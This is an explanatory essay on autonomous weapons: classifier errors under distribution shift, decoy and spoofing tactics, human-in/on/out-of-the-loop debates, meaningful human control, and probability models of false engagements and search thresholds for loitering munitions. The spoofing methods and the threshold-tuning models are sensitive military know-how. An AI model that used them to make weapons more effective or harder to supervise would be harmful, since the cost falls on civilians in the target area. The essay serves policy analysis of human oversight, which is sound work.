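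A trained image classifier learns from examples instead of following a rule that someone wrote. Engineers give the software thousands of pictures labelled with categories such as "military truck" or "person" (examples from Digi24's *„În câțiva ani, vom trăi ca în filmul Terminatorul”*). A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its answers mostly match the labels. The finished network may recognise a launcher by its shape, or by the tyre tracks that happened to surround launchers in the training pictures, and engineers can't easily tell which by looking at the numbers. Engineers can prove mathematically how some ordinary software will behave. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, pointed out that nobody could do this for learned systems,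 which left testing as the main check. By then, Google's driverless cars had covered more than two million kilometres on real roads and still needed more testing, and it is hard to imagine how a weapon could be tested that much in real conditions.

The mistakes of a trained network can also differ greatly from human ones. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes an experiment in which image classifiers identified pictures that looked like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. Those networks are old, and the experimenters were trying to fool them. Still, a commander who has to guess what else the weapon might mistake for a launcher will tend to think of things that look like launchers to people, and so may not foresee mistakes of this kind.

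Written rules can also surprise their users once there are enough of them. When eight American F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the International Date Line, a problem that testing hadn't revealed. Scharre cites estimates that rigorous testing can reduce coding errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per thousand lines. For the F-35 fighter, with more than 20 million lines of code, that would mean 2,000 to 10,000 errors.

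Scharre accepts that complex systems may behave well nearly all the time, and that more sophisticated software can handle more situations. But users don't know exactly which situations a system can handle, so when they decide where to send the weapon, they can't be sure it will behave well there.

### How the weapon comes to attack the wrong thing

Even in familiar conditions, software will sometimes misclassify a crane as a launcher. Planners can allow for such errors if testers have measured how often they happen, but this is much harder when conditions differ from those in the tests.

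Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how large the difference can be, using radar images of forty kinds of civilian vehicle. Shaya trained an image-recognition network on vehicles photographed by radar in two simple settings, sandstone and bare soil. On other pictures from those settings, the network named the right vehicle 96.8% of the time. On pictures from a factory, a city and a wood, it was right 22.8% of the time. (Guessing would get 2.5%.)

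Accuracy fell in the new settings partly because the network had learned the background. Shaya blanked out the vehicles and trained a network on what was left. It still named the missing vehicle 75.6% of the time in the familiar settings, but only 6.9% of the time in the new ones. Blanking out the background instead raised accuracy in the new settings to 30.8%, but most of the loss remained. Pretraining a network on about 180,000 radar images didn't solve the problem either.

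Accuracy also depended on viewing angle. In a separate experiment, it averaged 57% when the radar's downward angle was 15 degrees from the nearest one in the training pictures, and 26% when the gap was 45 degrees. Adding pictures from the test angle for only some vehicle types made the others harder to recognise. At a 45-degree gap, the network recognised 22.4% of the vehicles when no type had pictures from the test angle. When most types had them, it recognised only 9.0% of the vehicles from the remaining types, and mostly assigned them to types that had such pictures. A munition could misidentify a crane in the same way if its engineers had never photographed one from above.

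These figures aren't error rates for a weapon. Telling forty civilian models apart is harder than telling a launcher from a car, and an army would probably collect more training pictures. But each of Shaya's pictures contained exactly one vehicle, already located, and a real weapon has to find the vehicles first. The size of the drop does carry over, so a commander can't infer much from a 97% test score about how the weapon will perform in a place that looks unlike the test range.

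Engineers call this kind of difference a distribution shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several forms. If *x* is the picture and *y* is the correct label, here "target" or "not a target", three of them look like this for the munition:

- In a *covariate shift*, the pictures themselves change. Snow covers the launchers, or low sun alters the contrast.
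- A *label shift* changes p(*y*), the mix of targets and other things, but leaves p(*x*|*y*) alone. Launchers and cranes look the way they did in testing, but the box holds far more cranes.
- With a *concept shift*, p(*x*) stays the same and p(*y*|*x*) changes. The commander's own side has captured the launchers overnight, so the same picture now calls for the opposite answer.

Better cameras and more training pictures can help with snow. They can't help with captured launchers, because nothing in the picture has changed.

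The weapon's own scores can't be relied on to show that conditions have shifted. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) examines ways to estimate a radar detector's accuracy in the field from its outputs when nobody can check them. One common family of methods tends to overestimate accuracy when conditions have shifted. The paper proposes a better method, which compares the detector's outputs with the mix of labels in its training data. Presumably this works less well if the real mix has changed too, and people may not know before an attack how many launchers and cranes are in the box.

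Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, argues that battlefields will always vary more than the data used to build and test a weapon. He wants militaries to separate the failures they knew were possible from those nobody had thought of, which would help establish whose decision went wrong. A commander who launches a munition in snow, knowing that nobody has tested it in snow, has made a mistake in deploying it. It is harder to blame a commander for a failure nobody had thought of, such as one caused by crossing the International Date Line.

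Enemies will also try to cause errors. They can hack the weapon or send it false signals (spoofing). UNIDIR and Scharre both add "behavioural hacking", which means exploiting the weapon's predictable behaviour without touching its software. For example, if an enemy learns that the munition always attacks the first match, they can place a cheap dummy launcher at the edge of the box to use it up. Tom's Hardware reports that people in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones' image recognition. The same trick could protect a launcher, and an unscrupulous enemy might do the reverse and make a civilian lorry look like a launcher. Predictability helps a commander decide where to use a weapon, but UNIDIR notes that a commander may not want the weapon to act too predictably if that makes it easier to counter.

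Finally, the scene can change after activation while the weapon still works correctly. Suppose there are no civilians in the box at dawn, but twenty minutes into the search a line of refugees walks in and rests beside a launcher. The software correctly gives the launcher a high score, and the munition dives. The strike kills the refugees, but it isn't a mistaken engagement because the launcher was an intended target. UNIDIR also lists changes in the context for using force. If a ceasefire begins during the search, the launcher stops being an intended target, and hitting it is a mistaken engagement even though the machine worked correctly. In the basic version, nobody can send the munition information about either change.

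### Scharre's measure of operational risk

Scharre treats risk as the probability and consequences of a weapon behaving in ways its operators didn't intend. Scharre measures the consequences by the weapon's *damage potential*, the amount of damage it could do if it failed, before a person could correct it. This depends on the weapon's warhead, targets, rate of fire and ammunition supply, and on how far it can travel and how soon someone can intervene.

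Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars, two real and two imaginary, and supposes that they share a fault that makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely radar, so it would cause an accident only if the wrong object were in its seeker's view during that time. Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it is much more likely to find something to hit by mistake, though each Harpy can hit only one thing. The crew can stop launching more Harpys, but may be unable to recall those already in the air.

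The imaginary weapons are reusable drones that carry several missiles. One needs a person to approve each target, who can refuse further shots if something looks wrong. The other attacks without approval and could keep hitting the wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. It might also attack a real enemy radar at the wrong moment. Scharre warns that a government that sent this second drone on patrol during a crisis would in effect be letting it decide whether to start the fighting.

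An army also has to consider all the weapons of the same type that are active at once, because they run the same software. If a certain pattern of shadow makes one munition misidentify a crane as a launcher, every other copy that encounters that pattern will do the same. People make mistakes too, but Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make the same mistake in exactly the same way.

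A shared fault can make errors happen together without raising their average number. Suppose an army launches a hundred munitions a day, and each has a one in a hundred chance of attacking the wrong target. If the errors are independent, about one munition goes wrong on a typical day. If they all come from a shared fault that appears only in a rare kind of weather, the army might see ninety-nine days without an error and then have all hundred munitions go wrong on the next. The average is one error a day in both cases, but in the second the army may grow confident in the weapon before the fault appears.

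Scharre probably overstates the contrast with people somewhat. Soldiers share training, orders and faulty intelligence, and a false report that the enemy has painted its launchers green could mislead a whole brigade. Identical munitions also have an advantage, because engineers can correct a fault in all of them, which no one can do with soldiers' bad habits. But engineers have to find the fault first, and they can't correct it in munitions already in the air.

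A more basic objection is that damage potential leaves out probability. A weapon that could do terrible damage but almost never fails may be safer than one that fails often in small ways. Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control, but the failure rate is hard to know. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly will eventually fail in ways that nobody predicted, at a rate that often can't be calculated beforehand. If Perrow is right, a commander shouldn't put too much weight on a low estimated failure rate.

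The commander can limit the damage by choosing a smaller search area, a shorter search and fewer munitions. These limits don't require the software to recognise anything correctly, though a faulty navigation unit can still carry a munition outside the search area.

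## Human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

In the labels "human in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop", the loop is the cycle in which a system observes, picks a target and attacks. The notional munition could follow any of the three models. Nobody can stop the basic version from attacking, but its designers could have added a radio link and given a person some part in the engagement decision.

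- *In the loop*: a human must approve each engagement before it happens. The munition finds a vehicle, sends back a picture and keeps circling until an operator approves the attack.
- *On the loop*: the weapon engages by itself while a human watches and can stop it. The munition sends the same picture, waits a few seconds and dives unless the operator calls it off.
- *Out of the loop*: after activation no human can intervene, or none could in time. The basic version works like this.

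A person in the loop makes the engagement decision with the software's help. In the other two models, the weapon makes it. If the operator falls asleep, an in-the-loop munition runs out of time without attacking, while an on-the-loop munition attacks.

People make the deployment decision in all three models. Planners draw the search box and set the time limit and the firing threshold, and any operator deals only with what the munition finds in the box. If the box contains a building site, an operator in the loop has to reject one crane after another, and an operator on the loop has a few seconds to stop each dive. With people out of the loop, nobody can stop the munition from attacking the first crane that scores above the threshold. AIV/CAVV's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a report by two bodies that advise the Dutch government, states that people make the definitive decision to use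 force when they deploy and activate an autonomous weapon, rather than immediately before it strikes.

Definitions of the models vary slightly. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes Human Rights Watch's 2012 definitions, in which an out-of-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force "without any human input or interaction". No existing weapon literally fits that description, because someone has to launch or switch on every one. The Dutch advisers counted a fire-and-forget missile as in the loop because a person picks its target, even though nobody can call it back after launch.

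In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) choose between the models on practical grounds. Keeping a human in the loop suits separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a route. Keeping a human on the loop makes more sense when events move too fast for a person to approve each step. Leaving the human out of the loop may be appropriate when a system can't stay in regular contact with an operator.

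### A scale with five levels

"In the loop" covers very different jobs. It describes an operator who has studied a valley all morning and picks out a launcher, but also one who approves whatever the software proposes. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, separates these jobs on a five-level scale, which he adapted from research on how people supervise machines. The version below is from *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* by Amoroso and Tamburrini, who changed the last two levels slightly.

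| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | A guided missile fired at a tank that its crew has chosen |
| 2 | A program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them | A version of the notional munition that sends back pictures of five vehicles |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun, as its army seems to use it |
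| 4 | A program selects and engages targets, and a supervisor can override it and abort the attack | Phalanx, Iron Dome and the German air-defence gun MANTIS |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks targets to meet goals that people set at planning or activation, with no further human involvement | Harpy |

Amoroso and Tamburrini place only the guided missile and the air defences. The other placements follow from how the weapons work. Humans are in the loop at levels 1 to 3, on the loop at level 4 and out of the loop at level 5.

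The change to level 4 matters more than it seems to. Sharkey defines it as giving the human "restricted time to veto" the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe a supervisor who keeps the power to override, which assumes that the veto works. Sharkey rejects levels 3, 4 and 5, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. This appears to rule out Phalanx in automatic mode. Amoroso and Tamburrini, whose scale is nearly identical, would allow level 4 for purely defensive weapons such as Phalanx.

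A level also leaves out most of the deployment decision. A Harpy is at level 5 whether it is launched over open sea or over a city. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore make the required level depend on the mission, the place and the weapon's abilities. Their default is level 1 or 2. They would accept level 3 for an attack on targets that planners had already identified and mapped, or in a place such as a desert or the high seas if no civilians are there. They treat loitering, or reliance on what the weapon has learned from data, as a reason to return to level 1 or 2.

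### Twenty seconds

A veto does little good if the operator has no time to use it. Suppose a ship detects an incoming missile 20 seconds before it would hit. The ship's gun must open fire at least 3 seconds before impact, so the operator has at most 17 seconds. Checking the target's speed and course and making sure that it isn't a friendly aircraft takes 15 of them.

The operator has 17 seconds to approve a shot and needs 15 to assess each missile. That is enough time for one missile, but two arriving together need 30 seconds. Ten need 150 seconds, and the operator would have only 1.7 seconds for each. The captain could post ten operators at ten screens, if the ship had them and if each knew which missile to check. A single operator could keep up if the missiles arrived more than 15 seconds apart, but an enemy who knows this will fire them together.

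Moving the operator from in the loop to on the loop lets the gun shoot at all ten missiles, but gives the operator no more time to assess them. If the gun opens fire five seconds after detection, the operator is a third of the way through the first assessment. When time runs out, the result is missed targets if the operator is in the loop, because the gun holds its fire and the missiles get through. If the operator is on the loop, the gun fires at everything, which results in a mistaken engagement if one of the ten objects was a friendly aircraft.

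Under this kind of nominal supervision, someone sits at the console but can't affect the result. The US Army's C-RAM, a gun that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, comes close to this. An operator certifies the target, which formally puts C-RAM at level 3, but usually has little time to do so. DiNapoli quotes a former operator as saying that this limited involvement "starts to reach the limits of what humans can react to". Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that weapons with so little supervision are effectively out of the loop.

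Navies deal with large missile attacks by having people judge the attack as a whole instead of each missile, as when a crew puts Phalanx into automatic mode. Horowitz (2025) writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that an operator can do this when there are more incoming threats than a human can track and engage. Switching to automatic mode is a deployment decision, even though it may come only seconds before the gun fires.

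A supervisor who is too slow to stop the first shot may still stop the next. AIV/CAVV pointed out that the controllers of Goalkeeper, a gun on Dutch frigates that does the same job as Phalanx, may not be able to prevent an inappropriate engagement but can shut the system down afterwards. This is valuable with a gun that can fire repeatedly, but not with a munition that has only one warhead.

### Where to draw the loop

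Even with plenty of time, people can disagree about which model a weapon follows. Joseph Chapa, an American defence official, argues in the foreign-policy magazine Providence that the answer depends on what one includes in the loop. His example is the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. A pilot finds an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a chosen volume of sky, switches on its own radar, detects the aircraft and calculates a course to intercept it. The pilot is in the loop if it includes the decision to fire at that aircraft, but out of it if it covers only the calculation of the missile's course.

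The AMRAAM example is fairly easy to classify. The loop covers selecting and attacking a target, not steering the missile, so the pilot is in the loop, at least if the missile's radar finds the right aircraft. Other cases are harder. The US Air Force is developing unmanned aircraft to fly alongside piloted fighters, and Frank Kendall, then its secretary, compared the pilot's role to calling plays in American football. DiNapoli asks what to call the pilot if the unmanned aircraft departs from its orders to deal with a sudden threat to the fighter. The pilot didn't pick that target, but did bring the unmanned aircraft along, partly for protection.

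Experts give opposite answers to questions like this. DiNapoli cites Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former head of NATO, who considers a human out of the loop if they only give the initial order. The lawyer James Baker holds that a human is always in the loop in some manner, because a human writes the code and chooses to deploy the machine. They disagree about whether the loop includes the decision to deploy, not about what any machine does.

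In 2015, the Dutch advisers AIV/CAVV tried to settle this by distinguishing two loops. The "narrow loop" is the selection and engagement of a specific target. The "wider loop" is the whole targeting process, in which people set objectives, choose targets and weapons, plan the attack and consider the likely effects on civilians. An operator who launches a Harpy is out of the narrow loop but in the wider one. People would be "beyond the wider loop" only if they took no part in the targeting process.

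The Dutch government took up the idea in its reply to the report, which is in the parliamentary papers of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house. The government considers people to be in the wider loop because they program the target criteria and decide on deployment, even if they can't intervene afterwards. In a later exchange in the Tweede Kamer, the green party GroenLinks objected, saying the government should insist on control that is at least "on the loop".

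The wider loop is an accurate description, and it draws attention to the people who decided to deploy the weapon. It is much weaker as a test of whether a weapon is under enough control, because every deliberately launched weapon has a human in the wider loop, and so does a land mine. Amoroso and Tamburrini find the approach somewhat useful when planners know in advance that their targets exist and roughly where they are. They find it largely unhelpful for targets of opportunity, which a weapon finds as it searches, especially where there are civilians.

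AIV/CAVV's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022), an update of the earlier report, drops the terms "in", "on" and "beyond the loop" because they hadn't proved helpful in international talks. It adopts the five-level scale instead and calls for a ban on weapons at level 5. The 2015 report used Harpy as its main example of a weapon with the human out of the loop. The 2022 report, following a French definition, lists it as only partially autonomous, on the grounds that such weapons can't change their own criteria or start using force without a human. Yet Harpy fits the report's description of level 5 fairly well. Whether the ban would cover it seems to depend on whether launching it counts as human involvement, which is the same question the old terms raised about where to draw the loop.

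### Control and judgment

The US government has its own reason for avoiding both this vocabulary and the phrase "human control". Its 2018 paper for the UN expert group, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, distinguishes control over a weapon from judgment over the use of force. It describes an operator who could control every aspect of a weapon but only presses a button by reflex to approve each strike the weapon recommends. This operator has a great deal of control but exercises "little, if any, judgment".

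Someone can also exercise judgment without having control. A commander might spend a day confirming that a search box contains enemy launchers and nothing else that resembles them, then send in the basic munition. Nobody can stop it after launch, but the commander thought carefully before deciding to use force there.

The American delegation went further and argued that giving up control can serve people's intentions better. Its example was a system that takes control of a US Air Force aircraft about to fly into the ground, pulls it up and then returns control to the pilot. Hobbs and Li report that F-16 pilots began flying with this system in 2014, and that it has since saved thirteen of them. The comparison with weapons is limited, because hardly any pilot wants to hit the ground, so the system's designers could be sure of the pilot's intention years ahead. Weapon designers can't know years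 ahead which vehicles a commander will want to destroy in a particular valley, and the commander may not know exactly either.

The Dutch advisers seemed to take the opposite view. AIV/CAVV wrote in 2015 that meaningful human control always includes judgment, but judgment doesn't always include control, and they preferred control as the standard. Much of this difference comes from how the two sides define "control". The Americans mean the ability to operate the weapon, while the Dutch include informed decisions in the definition. The Dutch too said that pressing a button when it lights up, with no other information, isn't enough, so both would fault the reflexive operator. Since the Dutch counted planning as part of control, they might well have accepted the careful commander too.

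Sharkey's conditions for meaningful control include being able to notice changes after the planning stage and having a way to suspend the attack quickly. A commander who sends a munition that nobody can recall meets neither condition, so Sharkey would not count this as meaningful control, however good the judgment beforehand. AIV/CAVV answered such conditions by saying that people have fought without perfect knowledge of the target area since the invention of the catapult, and that only modern weapons let anyone abort an attack in flight. That is true, but the munition may search for half an hour, far longer than the few seconds a catapult stone is in the air.

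American policy also keeps some control in the ordinary sense by requiring a weapon to stop or get new instructions if it can't finish its job as intended. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, call this direct control. They use "indirect control" for the trust that people can place in a system's performance as a result of testing and training.

### A gun with an off switch and a missile with a box

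Two weapons are particularly hard to fit into the three models.

South Korea has placed the SGR-A1, a sentry gun developed by Samsung, along its side of the demilitarised zone. According to Firlej and Taeihagh, it finds targets with motion detectors but doesn't fire by itself. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite reports that it has a fully autonomous mode, which nobody seems to have activated. If an army activated that mode and gave a guard an off switch, the guard would nominally be on the loop.

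Suppose the guard has other work and glances at the screen once a minute, and the gun fires five seconds after it detects someone. The chance that a glance falls within those five seconds is 5/60, or one in twelve. Even then, the guard has less than five seconds to tell a soldier from a farmer. DiNapoli complains that the loop terms apply equally to a human who is awake at the switch and one who is asleep. Leins argues in *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* that once a system is active, a person on the loop will almost certainly be unable to pause, reflect and stop it. This is too sweeping, because if the gun tracked people for ten minutes as they crossed open ground before it fired, an attentive guard would have time to think and to telephone someone.

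An off switch also lets the guard reverse the decision to deploy the gun, which a veto over individual shots can't do. If the guard hears that villagers will cross the zone at noon to harvest a field, the guard can turn the gun off at half past eleven. This may prevent more mistakes than a veto that nobody could use in time.

Britain's Brimstone missile has a mode in which it searches for vehicles inside a "kill box" that its operator has marked on the ground. It can't loiter, so an operator will fire it only if convinced there are targets in the box. In 2015, AIV/CAVV classed it, like Harpy, as out of the loop. Amoroso and Tamburrini call it a borderline case. They contrast it with a salvo of missiles sent against "that specific line of enemy tanks", in which the missiles only divide up targets a person has already chosen. With Brimstone in this mode, they see no link between the operator's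 decision and the particular vehicle the missile hits.

The United States, by contrast, argues in its paper that a projectile that "selects" a target people have programmed into it is carrying out their intentions, and that nobody has delegated a decision to it. This seems right about responsibility, but it doesn't settle who chose the vehicle. As with the homing missiles described earlier, that depends on what else may be in view. If the box holds only four tanks that the operator has watched drive in, the missile's choice among them hardly matters, but it does matter if a lorry that resembles a tank may be there too. The difference mattered to Britain in practice. An earlier Brimstone had only the autonomous mode, which didn't fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that a person could direct to a chosen target with a laser.

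### What the labels are still good for

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) makes a more general criticism that covers AI decision systems of all kinds. It distinguishes two meanings of "loop". In a control loop, a sensor feeds a controller, which drives a motor or some other device, and instructions flow back along the path. Engineers can extend such a loop to include a person. In the everyday sense, a colleague who "keeps you in the loop" is only passing on news. The paper argues that most AI decision systems now in use have no return path, so there is no loop to put a human into, and the phrase "human in the loop" mostly makes the system sound safe. It calls this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing.

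Weapons are partly an exception, because a drone that steers by its camera has the kind of control loop that Wilson and colleagues accept in robotics. But their distinction between information and control still applies. If the basic munition sent back live video but accepted no commands, its operator would be in the loop in the everyday sense of being informed, but could do nothing to protect the people in the search box.

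Talk of loops can also lead investigators to look only at the operator. DiNapoli gives the example of the USS John S. McCain, an American destroyer that collided with a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy initially blamed the crew. Safety investigators later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely.

DiNapoli and Horowitz would both drop the terms for military AI. DiNapoli wants a standard of meaningful human control. Horowitz, who helped popularise the three models in a 2015 paper with Paul Scharre, wants to talk about human judgment before deployment. He also worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive in 2023, and he complains that officials keep saying it requires a human in the loop, when it doesn't.

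Still, the labels are a quick way to state what happens if nobody acts, which neither replacement does. Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think*, an article on that 2015 paper, pointed out that such categories let planners and lawmakers treat types of weapon differently. The labels work best when applied to one engagement decision by one weapon in a stated mode, along with how long the person has to act and what that person can see. Without those details, "on the loop" could describe an attentive guard with ten minutes to act or a sailor with five seconds to respond to ten missiles. "Out of the loop" needs the least explanation and is probably the most useful label for planners, because it means nobody will be able to correct a badly drawn search box after launch.

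## How mistakes in deployment raise or lower the weapon's mistakes

The harm done by a badly drawn search box depends on what is in it. A two-stage model with hypothetical numbers can show the size of the effect.

In the first stage, a commander decides whether to use the weapon and where. This determines how many targets (T) are in the box and how many other objects (C), such as lorries and cranes. In the second stage, the weapon examines each object once. It attacks a target with probability h, its hit rate, and attacks anything else with probability f, its false-engagement rate. On average:

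correct engagements = h × T

mistaken engagements = f × C

The notional munition can attack only once, which complicates the calculation. Suppose for now that the commander instead has a reusable drone with the same software and enough missiles to attack everything that reaches the threshold.

### One weapon in two places

Suppose the drone attacks 90% of targets (h = 0.9) and 2% of other objects (f = 0.02). One box is in remote country and the other is near a town.

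| | Remote box | Box near a town |
|---|---|---|
| Targets (T) | 10 | 2 |
| Other objects (C) | 40 | 400 |
| Correct engagements | 9 | 1.8 |
| Mistaken engagements | 0.8 | 8 |
| Share of attacks that are mistaken | 8% | 82% |

The drone makes 9.8 attacks on average in either box, with the same software and threshold. The difference in the last row comes entirely from where a person chose to deploy it.

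Dividing the first formula by the second separates the weapon's contribution from that of the place:

correct ÷ mistaken = (h ÷ f) × (T ÷ C)

The weapon's factor, h ÷ f, is 45 in both boxes, but the place's factor is 10/40 in the remote box and 2/400 near the town. The drone therefore makes about eleven correct engagements for each mistaken one in the remote box, and more than four mistaken engagements for each correct one near the town. To make it as reliable near the town as in the remote box without changing its hit rate, engineers would have to reduce the share of other objects it attacks from one in fifty to one in 2,500.

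Statisticians call the proportion of objects that are targets the base rate. Here it is 20% in the remote box and about 0.5% near the town. A test report can leave out the base rate and still be accurate, so it's easy to overlook. The drone leaves 98% of non-targets alone in both boxes, but 92% of its attacks will be correct in the remote box and 18% near the town. A commander who sees only the 98% figure in a test report might think it means that 98% of attacks will be correct.

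An average can also make the remote box look safer than it is. The drone makes an average of 0.8 mistaken engagements there, but if it judges each of the forty objects independently, it has a 55% chance (1 − 0.98⁴⁰) of making at least one. A commander who can't accept even one mistaken engagement shouldn't use this drone in either place.

Engineers who work on autonomous weapons have long known that the rate of false attacks depends on the place as well as the sensor. *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) calculates this rate per square kilometre by multiplying the density of objects that could be mistaken for targets by the chance of attacking each one. The rate is much lower for a munition looking for a Scud missile launcher in the desert than for one looking for a command van near a highway junction. According to Jacques, earlier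 analyses found this rate to be the most critical factor in whether these munitions succeed. In one example, a munition searches 50 square kilometres for a single target, and its chance of success starts to fall rapidly once the rate exceeds one false attack per hundred square kilometres.

### When a person's mistake makes the weapon safer

Suppose a commander faces 100 situations, of which 80 resemble the remote box and 20 resemble the box near the town. Assume that using the drone is justified in the 80 and unjustified in the 20.

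| Where the commander uses the drone | Correct engagements | Mistaken engagements | Missed targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 80 remote boxes only | 720 | 64 | 120 |
| All 100 boxes | 756 | 224 | 84 |
| Only 60 of the remote boxes | 540 | 48 | 300 |

A commander with perfect judgment uses the drone only in the 80 remote boxes. The drone still makes 64 mistaken engagements, because its software isn't perfect. A commander who uses it everywhere makes 20 mistaken deployments, which add 160 mistaken engagements.

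Now suppose the commander mistakenly withholds the drone in 20 suitable situations. The drone then makes 48 mistaken engagements, 16 fewer than under perfect judgment, because it attacks less often. It is no more reliable, since 8% of its attacks still go wrong. But an inquiry that counted only mistaken engagements would rate this commander the best of the three.

Avoiding those 16 mistakes means giving up 180 targets, or about eleven for each mistake. By comparison, a commander who has been using the drone everywhere and stops using it near towns avoids 160 mistaken engagements and gives up 36 targets, roughly one for every four or five mistakes avoided. Both changes are more cautious, but being cautious where the drone works well means giving up fifty times as many targets per mistake avoided. An army that wants fewer mistaken engagements should therefore look first for mistaken deployments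 to stop.

Missed targets can lead to deaths too. Suppose that one person dies for every two launchers that escape, and that each mistaken engagement kills three people. Withholding the drone in the 20 suitable situations then prevents 48 deaths but leads to 90 others. Withholding it near the town prevents 480 deaths and leads to 18 others.

Different figures would change the answers. Using the drone in a remote box does more good than harm only if a mistaken engagement is less than about eleven times as bad as a missed target. Someone who thinks it is twenty times as bad would consider the remote boxes unsuitable too and not deploy the drone at all.

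The model can't supply these weights, partly because different people bear the risks. Felter and Shapiro (2017), in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy*, recall a case that the philosopher Michael Walzer took from a First World War memoir. British soldiers were clearing a French town where Germans might be hiding in the cellars. Shouting a warning before throwing a grenade down the stairs would give any French family a chance to answer, but would also let any German shoot first. Walzer holds that soldiers must accept this extra risk. Felter and Shapiro think the law all but requires commanders to balance harm to civilians against military value, but that it is never completely clear how much risk their own soldiers must take.

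### Stricter thresholds

A commander can also be cautious by raising the firing threshold. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers h to 0.6 and f to 0.005. In the remote box, the drone now makes 6 correct engagements and 0.2 mistaken ones. This avoids three-quarters of the mistakes but loses a third of the hits, or five hits for each mistake avoided. With these numbers, a strict threshold loses fewer hits per mistake avoided than keeping the drone at home in situations that suit it. A strict threshold is still a mistake if the launchers are about to fire on a city.

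A strict threshold doesn't make up for sending the drone to a badly chosen place. Near the town, the drone still makes 2 mistaken engagements and only 1.2 correct ones. The commander could avoid both mistakes by not sending it, but would also lose the 1.2 correct engagements.

Michael Santoro argues in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that people should decide in advance how to balance mistaken engagements against missed targets.

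### A munition with one shot

For the notional munition, a mistaken engagement also ends the search.

Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, model this kind of weapon. In their simplest scenario, a munition flies once over an area that contains one target and a random number of false targets. If C is the expected number of false targets, the chance that the munition attacks the real one is, in the notation used above:

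h × (1 − e^(−fC)) ÷ (fC)

To attack the target, the munition has to reach it without attacking something else first, and then recognise it. The probability of recognition is h, and the rest of the formula gives the probability of getting that far, averaged over all the places where the target might be. Kish and colleagues also relate h and f by a curve, so that a looser threshold raises both.

With 25 false targets expected, the best threshold gives an h of 0.723. The munition attacks the target 53.5% of the time and a false target 31.8% of the time, and otherwise finds nothing to attack. To limit false attacks to at most 20% of the time, planners must use a stricter threshold, which reduces attacks on the target to 48.3% of the time.

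A threshold that is too lax can also make both kinds of error more common. If planners lowered it until h reached 0.9, the same formulas would give a 38% chance of attacking the target and a 61% chance of attacking a false one. The munition would recognise the target more reliably, but it would usually have destroyed itself attacking a false target before reaching the real one.

The size of the search area matters even more. In another scenario, planners let the munition search in widening circles around the target's reported position, out to ten times the standard error of the report. With the best fixed threshold, it attacks the target 61.5% of the time and a false target 38.5% of the time. To meet the 20% limit, the planners have to make the threshold so strict that the munition attacks the target only 5.7% of the time.

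The planners would do much better to shrink the circle. With a fifth of the radius, it still contains the target 86% of the time. By Kish and colleagues' formulas, the munition can then attack the target about 55% of the time while staying within the 20% limit. Correcting the search area therefore lowers the chance of a hit by a few percentage points, while keeping the oversized area and tightening the threshold eliminates nearly all hits.

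Kish and colleagues also consider a munition that changes its threshold in flight. In the simplest scenario, with no limit on false attacks, the best plan is to keep lowering the threshold until, near the end of the search, the munition will attack anything it finds, because an unused munition is wasted. They call this "go for broke". It raises the chance of attacking the target by at most 3.4% over the best fixed threshold. Many commanders would probably think this gain too small to justify a weapon that becomes less selective toward the end of its search.

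To choose a threshold, planners have to estimate how many false targets there are, and they may be wrong. Rosario (2007), in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, a thesis that builds on this model, recommends overestimating. Suppose planners expect 25 false targets and set the threshold to meet the 20% limit. The formulas give these results for different true numbers:

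| Actual number of false targets expected in the area | Attacks the target | Attacks a false target | Attacks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 9% | 38% |
| 25 | 48% | 20% | 32% |
| 100 | 32% | 56% | 12% |

If the planners overestimate the number of false targets, the munition stays well within the limit, so this is another human mistake that makes the weapon safer. Rosario also expects the result to be close to the best possible, but that depends on the size of the error. Planners who knew there were only about 10 false targets could have used a looser threshold, stayed within the limit and attacked the target 66% of the time instead of 53%. Underestimating is more dangerous, because the munition may attack false targets far more often than the planners meant to allow.

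Rosario reports that the theory agreed closely with a detailed computer simulation and with an experiment using a remote-controlled car whose camera looked for coloured shapes. These tests support the mathematics, but the car experiment can't show how often a munition would confuse a crane with a launcher.

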